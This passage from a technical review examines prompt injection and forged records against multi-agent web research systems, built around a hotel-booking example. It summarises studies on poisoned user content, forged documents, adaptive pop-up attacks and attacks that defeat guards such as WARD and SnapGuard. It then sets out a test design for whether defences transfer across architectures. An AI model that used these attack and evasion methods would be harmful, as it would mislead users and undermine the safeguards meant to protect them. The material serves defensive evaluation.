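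In a separate simulation, stronger models were often easier to fool. The documents were part of the prompt, so no agent could search a store for the original. Opus 5 adopted the claim in a forged document 91% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 100%, compared with 26% for Haiku 4.5 and 5% for Llama-3.3-70B. A stronger model's advantage may therefore depend on having a genuine record to compare with the false one, which is often unavailable for hotel reviews.

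The experiments also made delegation riskier than it has to be. In Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools, so it couldn't open a suspicious file itself. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check that it had. An ordinary user's orchestrator would usually keep its file tools.

Subagents do not necessarily run on weaker models by default, although the paper claims they do. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a subagent normally runs on the same model as its parent unless the user or Claude chooses another. One exception is the built-in search subagent, which may run on Opus when the parent runs on Fable. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the same rule for Codex, although its examples give a smaller model to agents that explore code or look up documentation. Newer guidance from OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-Terra, the weak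 reader in the tests, for fast scans. A weaker subagent is realistic, but it is often the builder's choice.

### False records give a filter no instruction to find

The explicit injection failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried it, though they don't publish the counts. The forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records with a wrong fact in them, and they contained no instructions.

A false hotel review can work the same way. If a guest falsely writes that all the noise complaints about the second hotel date from before its renovation, the review contains no command for DataFilter to delete, and WARD might reasonably pass the page. Wang and Mannby didn't run either filter on their forgeries, so nobody knows how many the filters would flag. Multi-CaMeL and masking don't solve this either, because a false claim can still pass through as data, and an answer of the right type can still be wrong.

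To detect the falsehood, a system would have to assess whether there is good reason to believe the review, for example by comparing the dates of the complaints with the date of the renovation or checking whether other guests mention building work. This requires a capable model with access to several sources, whereas an instruction detector can check one page at a time.

### Poisoned pages in web research

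Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied systems that search the web rather than a file store with catalogue numbers. These systems turn one question into many searches, divide the research among several agents and write a report with citations. The study used three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

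The researchers asked 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 product comparisons. An attacker can therefore reach many users by adding text to one page, without knowing what anyone will ask.

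To avoid putting false text on the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results and added the text before the agents received them. In one example, they appended a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist, to a snippet from Reddit. Co-STORM's report listed Sol Azteca among real restaurants as "highly recommended". The added sentence urges people to choose the restaurant, as an advertisement would, but it doesn't instruct an AI system to do anything.

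The next table shows what happened when they added about 13 words to the snippet of one page per group of questions:

| System | Runs that retrieved the page | Reports that named the false product or place | Share naming it when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

OmniThink selects the passages most similar to the topic of each part of its report, which may explain its lower rates. Much of the false text still got through because it was on topic. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The added words made up at most 4% of the text the systems retrieved, but the false product or place appeared in 30–53% of the reports from runs that had found a poisoned thread.

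After the researchers published a draft, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported real attempts of this kind. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences:

- Blocking every site on a list of public platforms removes the false text along with genuine experience, such as the reviews in the hotel task. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that this score is not very sensitive to a change of sources.
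- Some filters look for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict. This can catch the garbled strings that automated attacks produce. Here the poisoned snippets were more fluent than ordinary posts, so the filter would tend to discard the genuine ones.
- Comparing a poisoned report with a clean report on the same question didn't reveal the attack, because most of the text stayed the same.

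They also estimated that having a language model screen every snippet from a public platform would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, but they didn't test how well the screening would work.

These results confirm that false text can pass through several web-reading agents into a final answer. They don't show that weaker readers make this more likely, since every system used one model for all its agents. The study also didn't test a single agent on the same pages for comparison. The researchers couldn't attack OpenAI's or Google's research products without publishing false text, but they compared the sources those products cite. Public platforms accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product, so the choice of sources may affect exposure considerably.

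### Explicit injections and cheaper models

Explicit injected instructions still succeed against some models, and a subagent that reads pages with a weaker model may be more likely to follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action without giving any sign of it in its final answer to the user.

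Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, the cheaper ones were somewhat more vulnerable, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. These rates count every failed attempt along the way, so they greatly understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Haiku's scores here are nearly as good as Opus's, but the same Haiku model adopted the stacked forgery in 136 of 180 runs, compared with one for the newer Opus 5. Resisting a command and noticing a false record appear to be different abilities, so a model needs testing on both.

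General ability also doesn't reliably predict resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. A reader with the same benchmark scores as the orchestrator may therefore still be less robust.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones, and none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded against Opus 4.5.

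An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model can therefore expect it to work on many weaker models that read pages, including ones from other companies. Because this pattern is one-way, the orchestrator may look safer than it is if a builder tests it with attacks that fooled the browsing subagent.

Attackers in the competition could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, while someone planting an injection in a hotel review would have to guess. They could also adapt attacks that had worked on other models, which may have increased the transfer rates. The models date from 2025. Each worked alone, so the competition did not directly test whether an injection that fools a subagent carries over into its report.

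### Choosing and checking the reader

The clearest evidence supports running the browsing subagent on a model as strong as the orchestrator. In the commercial products, this produced at most one harmful answer in 180 wherever the researchers tested it. However, they tested it only on forgeries that the strong model could detect alone, and it would probably do little against a clean correction. It also gives up much of the saving from using a weaker model, since Wang and Mannby say that cheaper models often cost a tenth as much per token. In the hotel system, the builder could instead use a cheaper model for the messaging subagent, which reads no pages. Nobody has tested that arrangement, and the messaging subagent would still need a rule limiting whom it can message.

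Passing the source along with the summary worked best in a simulation where an attacker misled a worker agent, which then reported to one of five strong models. The strong models made no errors in 780 runs when they received the source, but without it they repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker had been fooled. That failure rate is unsurprising, because a model that receives only a false report has nothing to check it against.

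This remedy has a serious drawback in a web system, because it would expose the orchestrator to the planted instructions that masking and multi-CaMeL are meant to keep away from it. As a compromise, ordinary code could attach a few typed facts to each finding, such as the date of the review, whether the site confirmed the stay and how many reviews the account has written. The orchestrator would then have some evidence of where a claim came from without reading the claim itself. This approach is untested, and a patient attacker could build up a reviewer account with a convincing history.

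A smaller step is for a verifier to require the subagent to quote the original record. In a real harness, this reduced harmful answers from 15 of 40 runs without a defence to 3 of 40. In a web system, the quotation would need a data channel like multi-CaMeL's.

The orchestrator can also check the evidence itself. When Wang and Mannby instructed it to read the record, it gave no harmful answers in 40 runs. A quarantined model could instead check only the reviews that decide the ranking and return typed answers to the orchestrator, but none of these studies measured how well that works.

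The simplest defence tested was to tell the verifier only that the store might be unreliable. This reduced the harmful answers to 1 in 40, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with quotations. The researchers don't report how a verifier given this warning treats genuine corrections. If a hotel truthfully announces that its pool has closed, an agent given the same warning might dismiss the notice and recommend the hotel for its pool.

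## Testing whether a defence carries over from one agent to many

A builder who wants to know whether a filter such as WARD or DataFilter would protect the whole hotel system may not find a published answer. Two arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 returned ten papers, none of which appeared to test the same page filter in matched single-agent and multi-agent designs. Such a study may exist, because the searches covered only arXiv and six of the ten papers were checked only through excerpts.

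The nearest published comparison is in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), where a malicious email told an assistant to run a script that would steal the user's private login keys. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 2–4% of trials against a single agent and in 56–80% against a multi-agent system. But the two designs used different harnesses, and the researchers rewrote the attack for the multi-agent system using a template from earlier multi-agent work. The gap could therefore come from the design, the harness or the wording. The study also didn't compare a defence across the two designs.

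### Seven configurations

A fair test changes only the design (single-agent or multi-agent) and the defence, and keeps the models, tasks, tools and attacks the same. For the hotel task, the single agent would have the tools to open pages and send messages, which the multi-agent system divides between two subagents. Every role should run on the same model, because a weaker model reading the pages can cause errors unrelated to dividing the work. The filter should also receive the user's original request in both designs. Otherwise it would assess pages against that request in one design and against a subagent's brief in the other.

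| Defence | One agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Filter on pages the browsing agent opens | Yes | Yes |
| Filter on everything any agent reads from outside | Yes | Yes |
| The same filter, plus a protected boundary between agents | Not applicable | Yes |

The protected boundary could be multi-CaMeL's separate data channel or a rule that subagents return only typed answers. Each comparison then answers a different question:

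- **One agent against several, with no defence:** how much does dividing the work change the risk?
- **No defence against the page filter:** how much does the filter help in this design?
- **Page filter against filter on every read:** how many attacks arrive by other routes, such as search snippets and PDFs?
- **Filter on every read against filter plus boundary:** how many attacks get past the filter but fail at the boundary?

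An eighth configuration, with a protected boundary and no filter, would be worth adding. If it performs as well as the filter and boundary together, the filter may not be worth using.

Before testing attacks, the builder should check that the two designs perform about equally well on harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this when they turned AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. Dividing the tools changed the models' completion rates by between −4.1 and +5.2 percentage points. With only 97 tasks, each rate had a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the check could rule out only large differences.

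### Transfer is a change in the defence's effect

A defence transfers if it does as much good in the multi-agent design as in the single-agent one. The final attack success rate can't establish this, because the two designs may start from different levels of risk. These invented figures show why:

| System | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20% | 4% | 80% |
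| Multi-agent system A | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Multi-agent system B | 5% | 4% | 20% |

With the filter on, attacks succeed more often against System A than against the single agent, but the filter removes the same share of successful attacks in both. System B has the same attack success rate as the single agent once the filter is on, although the filter removes only a small share of the successful attacks against System B.

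If *E* is the fall in ASR that the filter causes in a design, the simplest measure of transfer is:

Transfer gap = *E*(several agents) − *E*(one agent)

For system A, the gap is 40 − 16 = 24 percentage points in the multi-agent system's favour, even though the share removed is the same. The builder should report both measures and decide before the test which one to use to judge whether the defence carries over.

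Wu and colleagues used a logistic regression with terms for the harness, the model and their interaction, and allowed for some tasks being harder than others. A transfer test could use the same kind of regression with terms for the design, the defence and their interaction. The interaction term would estimate how much the defence's effect, measured in odds, depends on the design.

### Calibration with harmless tasks

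Wu and colleagues use their paired harmless tasks to separate resistance from inability. They assign one of three outcomes to each pair of attack and harmless task:

- **Attack success:** the agent carries out the unsafe action.
- **Defence success:** the agent doesn't carry out the unsafe action but completes the harmless task.
- **Capability failure:** the agent does neither.

With *T* attack tasks, *S* attack successes, *D* defence successes and *C* capability failures, the rates are:

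Calibrated ASR = *S* / (*T* − *C*)

Defence success rate = *D* / (*T* − *C*)

Task completion rate = (*T* − *C*) / *T*

Suppose a single agent and a multi-agent system each face 200 attacks, and 40 succeed against each. The single agent fails 60 of the paired harmless tasks, and the multi-agent system fails 10.

| | Single agent | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack successes | 40 | 40 |
| Capability failures | 60 | 10 |
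| Defence successes | 100 | 150 |
| Raw ASR | 40/200 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Calibrated ASR | 40/140 = 28.6% | 40/190 = 21.1% |
| Task completion rate | 70% | 95% |

The raw rates are equal, but the single agent carried out a larger share of the attacks it was capable of. This calculation assumes that no agent failed the harmless task in a pair where the attack succeeded. If ten of the single agent's 60 harmless-task failures were in such pairs, only 50 pairs would count as capability failures, and its calibrated rate would be 40/150, or 26.7%.

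The two calibrated rates also cover different tasks. The multi-agent system's 190 may include harder tasks that the single agent couldn't do, so the builder should also compare the designs on the tasks that both can do, which would number between 130 and 140 in this example.

A defence can also distort the calibration. If a filter deletes a download button, the agent will fail at both the attacker's task and the harmless download. The formula would treat this as a lack of ability, when the filter actually blocked too much. A better method is to select the tasks using runs without the defence, keep the same set for every defence, and report the filter's damage to harmless tasks separately.

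### What zero successes prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard method that still works when there are no successes. For zero successes in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For 180 trials this gives 3.84/183.84, or about 2.1%, so 0 successes out of 180 is compatible with a true rate of about one in 50. With five trials, the upper end is 43%, and with MultiAgentDojo's 949 it is 0.4%. A tester needs about 380 trials without a success to bring the upper end down to 1%.

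The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. MultiAgentDojo's 949 attacked tasks combine 97 user tasks with only 35 attacker goals. If a model always resisted or always followed a given goal, the test would effectively contain 35 trials, and the upper end of the interval would be 9.9%. The effective number of trials is probably between 35 and 949.

A 2% chance per attempt also matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 35 attempts. *PromptArmor* (2025) partly accounts for repeated attempts by reporting a combined rate, which counts an attacker's goal as reached if any one of four attacks succeeds.

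Estimating transfer requires more trials than estimating a single rate, because the calculation combines four rates, each with its own error. With 200 tasks per configuration and success rates of around 20%, the transfer gap has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 tasks per configuration. Using the same tasks in every configuration can narrow the margin, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out.

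### Attacks adapted to the defence

These calculations apply only to the kinds of attack tested. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* shows how much the result can change when the attacker knows the defence. The researchers placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, but their buttons led to an attacker's page or a malicious download. Against a browser agent protected by SnapGuard, fixed pop-ups succeeded in 15.9% of runs. The success rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker had a description of SnapGuard and saw its output after each attempt.

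The fixed pop-ups alone defeated WARD. They succeeded in 87.0% of runs with the larger version of WARD and 89.3% with no defence. This is an important limit on WARD's strong results elsewhere, although the agent ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters that was easy to fool. WARD may have missed the pop-ups because they contained no openly malicious command.

The researchers gave the attacker at most ten attempts per page, then tested the chosen version in three new runs. The separate final test matters because an attack can succeed once by luck. For a transfer test, the attacker should have the same goals, knowledge and number of attempts in every configuration, but be free to change the wording. The builder can then compare the configurations twice, once with identical attack texts and once with texts adapted to each configuration.

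Adapting the attacks may even change which design looks safer. Syros, Rose and colleagues, in *MUZZLE*, built an automated attacker and ran it against Browser Use, which has one decision loop, and Agent-E, which has a planner and a browsing agent. Both used GPT-4o. In 15 runs on each, with attacks developed separately for the two harnesses, the results were:

| Harness | Adopted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
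|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 11 | 3 |
| Agent-E | 9 | 7 |

Syros and colleagues suggest that Agent-E's planner couldn't intervene because it received only a yes-or-no confirmation of each step, although Agent-E's developers say it receives a written summary. Browser Use sometimes noticed the problem and returned to the user's task. Agent-E had been the safer of the two against Wu and colleagues' fixed attacks with the same model. However, the tasks differed, and a gap between three and seven successes in 15 runs could easily be due to chance.

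### Attacks aimed at the boundary

An attack that fools the browsing subagent may disappear when that subagent writes its report, so a better test of the boundary between agents uses text that a careful summary would keep. For example, a review could present the outside address as the hotel's contact for group bookings. The subagent would then have a good reason to include the address in its report, and the orchestrator might copy it into the messaging brief.

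The builder can also test the boundary without using a web page, by writing the planted text into the browsing subagent's report. If the attack succeeds, the boundary is weak, even if the filter currently blocks such text.

A harsher version replaces the subagent with one that tries to mislead the others. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, using five simulated multi-agent systems, including a travel planner and a personal assistant. The hostile agent couldn't carry out the harmful action itself, so it had to persuade another agent to do it. These attacks succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the model, and were much more effective than planted instructions. The method measures what happens after an attacker has full control of one agent, not how often instructions planted in a hotel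 review would succeed.

The search also needs enough attempts. One of MUZZLE's attacks had to lead an agent from a page of classified advertisements to a separate database and make it delete a table. It did not fully succeed on the initial attempt or after the first revision. A tester who stopped there would have reported no complete successes, but later revisions succeeded in two of the five runs.

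### Recording where an attack stops

A final success rate doesn't tell the builder which defence did the work. For the unwanted copy in the hotel system, the test should record whether the attack reached each of these points:

1. The planted review is in the browsing subagent's prompt.
2. The outside address is in the subagent's report.
3. The address is in the orchestrator's plan or in the messaging brief.
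4. The messaging subagent tries to send a message to it.
5. The message arrives.

Giving every attack its own outside address makes the logs easy to search. Searching them won't detect a false ranking, because the subagent can report one without repeating anything from the review. To detect one, the builder has to compare the ranking with the one the system gives without the review.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* measures how far an attack gets at three levels: the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the attacker's goal. An attack can skip levels. In the fixed tests of SnapGuard with an agent that worked from screenshots alone, the agent never interacted with the attacker's page but still completed the attacker's goal in 24.3% of all runs. In those runs, a single click started a download without opening another page.

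The test should check the agents' actions rather than rely on their own accounts. In the *INFUSE* tests, agents rarely refused an attack explicitly, so counting refusals would miss many of the attacks that failed. Wu and colleagues put a script in each test page to record clicks and form entries, which works the same way for every harness. In the hotel system, the builder would also need to monitor a test inbox, because the messaging subagent never opens a page.

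A language model is less reliable than fixed rules at judging whether an attack succeeded. In a sample of 100 runs, Nöther and colleagues found that fixed rules agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time and a language model 80%. The model often judged successful attacks to have failed because they differed slightly from the attack description, for example when a message asked for payment information instead of credit card details.

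### Task completion, false alarms and cost

The test should also measure how many user tasks each configuration completes, both with and without an attack.

False alarms need testing in both designs too, because the same guard can raise far more of them with one agent than with another. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a guard called DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs by an agent that received screenshots and page elements, but only five of 60 by an agent that received screenshots alone. The researchers also retrained another guard, WARD, on their own attack pages, which reduced successful attacks to zero. But with the agent that received both screenshots and page elements, the retrained version flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%.

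Syros and colleagues ran existing detectors on their recorded pages. One flagged 89.5% of the pages with planted instructions, but it also flagged 98.2% of the clean ones.

False alarms can add up when a system checks every message between agents. In the six-agent system that Paul and Nandy tested, the sanitizer had a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a typical run contained 15 messages. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm. Signing and sanitizing the 15 messages added only 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds.

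The cost of a configuration should include repeated attempts and the time people spend answering alarms. Dividing this total by the number of completed tasks is fairer than using the cost per run, because a system that stops early on most tasks costs little per run but completes few of them.

### Choosing a test bed

No existing test bed covers everything in this procedure. WASP places manually written instructions on working copies of websites, but according to Syros and colleagues, the instructions and their locations are fixed. DoomArena is a framework for adding attacks to existing test environments, including BrowserGym for web agents. *PromptArmor* explains that AgentDojo scores each run by comparing the final state of the accounts and files with the expected state.

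| Test bed | Rendered pages | Several agents | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Yes | No | No |
| DoomArena | Yes, through BrowserGym | Only if the tester adds them | Only if the tester adds them |
| AgentDojo | No | No | No |
| MultiAgentDojo | No | Yes | No |
| WebTrap Farm, from Wu and colleagues | Yes | In two of six harnesses | No |
| MUZZLE | Yes | In one of two harnesses | Yes |

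AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo are the easiest starting point, because they provide the same tasks and tools in single-agent and multi-agent versions. A builder could add DataFilter to both and compare its effect. This would test the filter on tool results, but not on screenshots or page structure. WebTrap Farm has realistic pages and paired harmless tasks, but its page attacks end with an action on the page itself, such as a download, so they don't test whether planted text can reach another agent with different tools.

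MUZZLE is the most useful for finding new attacks. It records how an agent carries out a harmless task, chooses places on the pages where an ordinary user could add text, and tries different wordings there. If an attack fails in a full run, MUZZLE changes the wording or the location. In 30 runs, its attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for WASP's template. That comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. One successful search took about 15 minutes. At that speed, testing 200 tasks in seven configurations would take about 350 hours of computing time, though a builder could run many searches at once.

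MUZZLE would need two changes for the hotel system. First, a transfer test needs the filter to be active during the search. Syros and colleagues ran their agents without a defence and tried the detectors on the recordings afterwards. Second, to find attacks on the boundary, the builder would have to score each wording by what the orchestrator then writes in the messaging brief. MUZZLE instead tries each wording on the first model call that contains the planted text. In the hotel system, the browsing subagent makes that call, so the search would favour wordings that fool that subagent.
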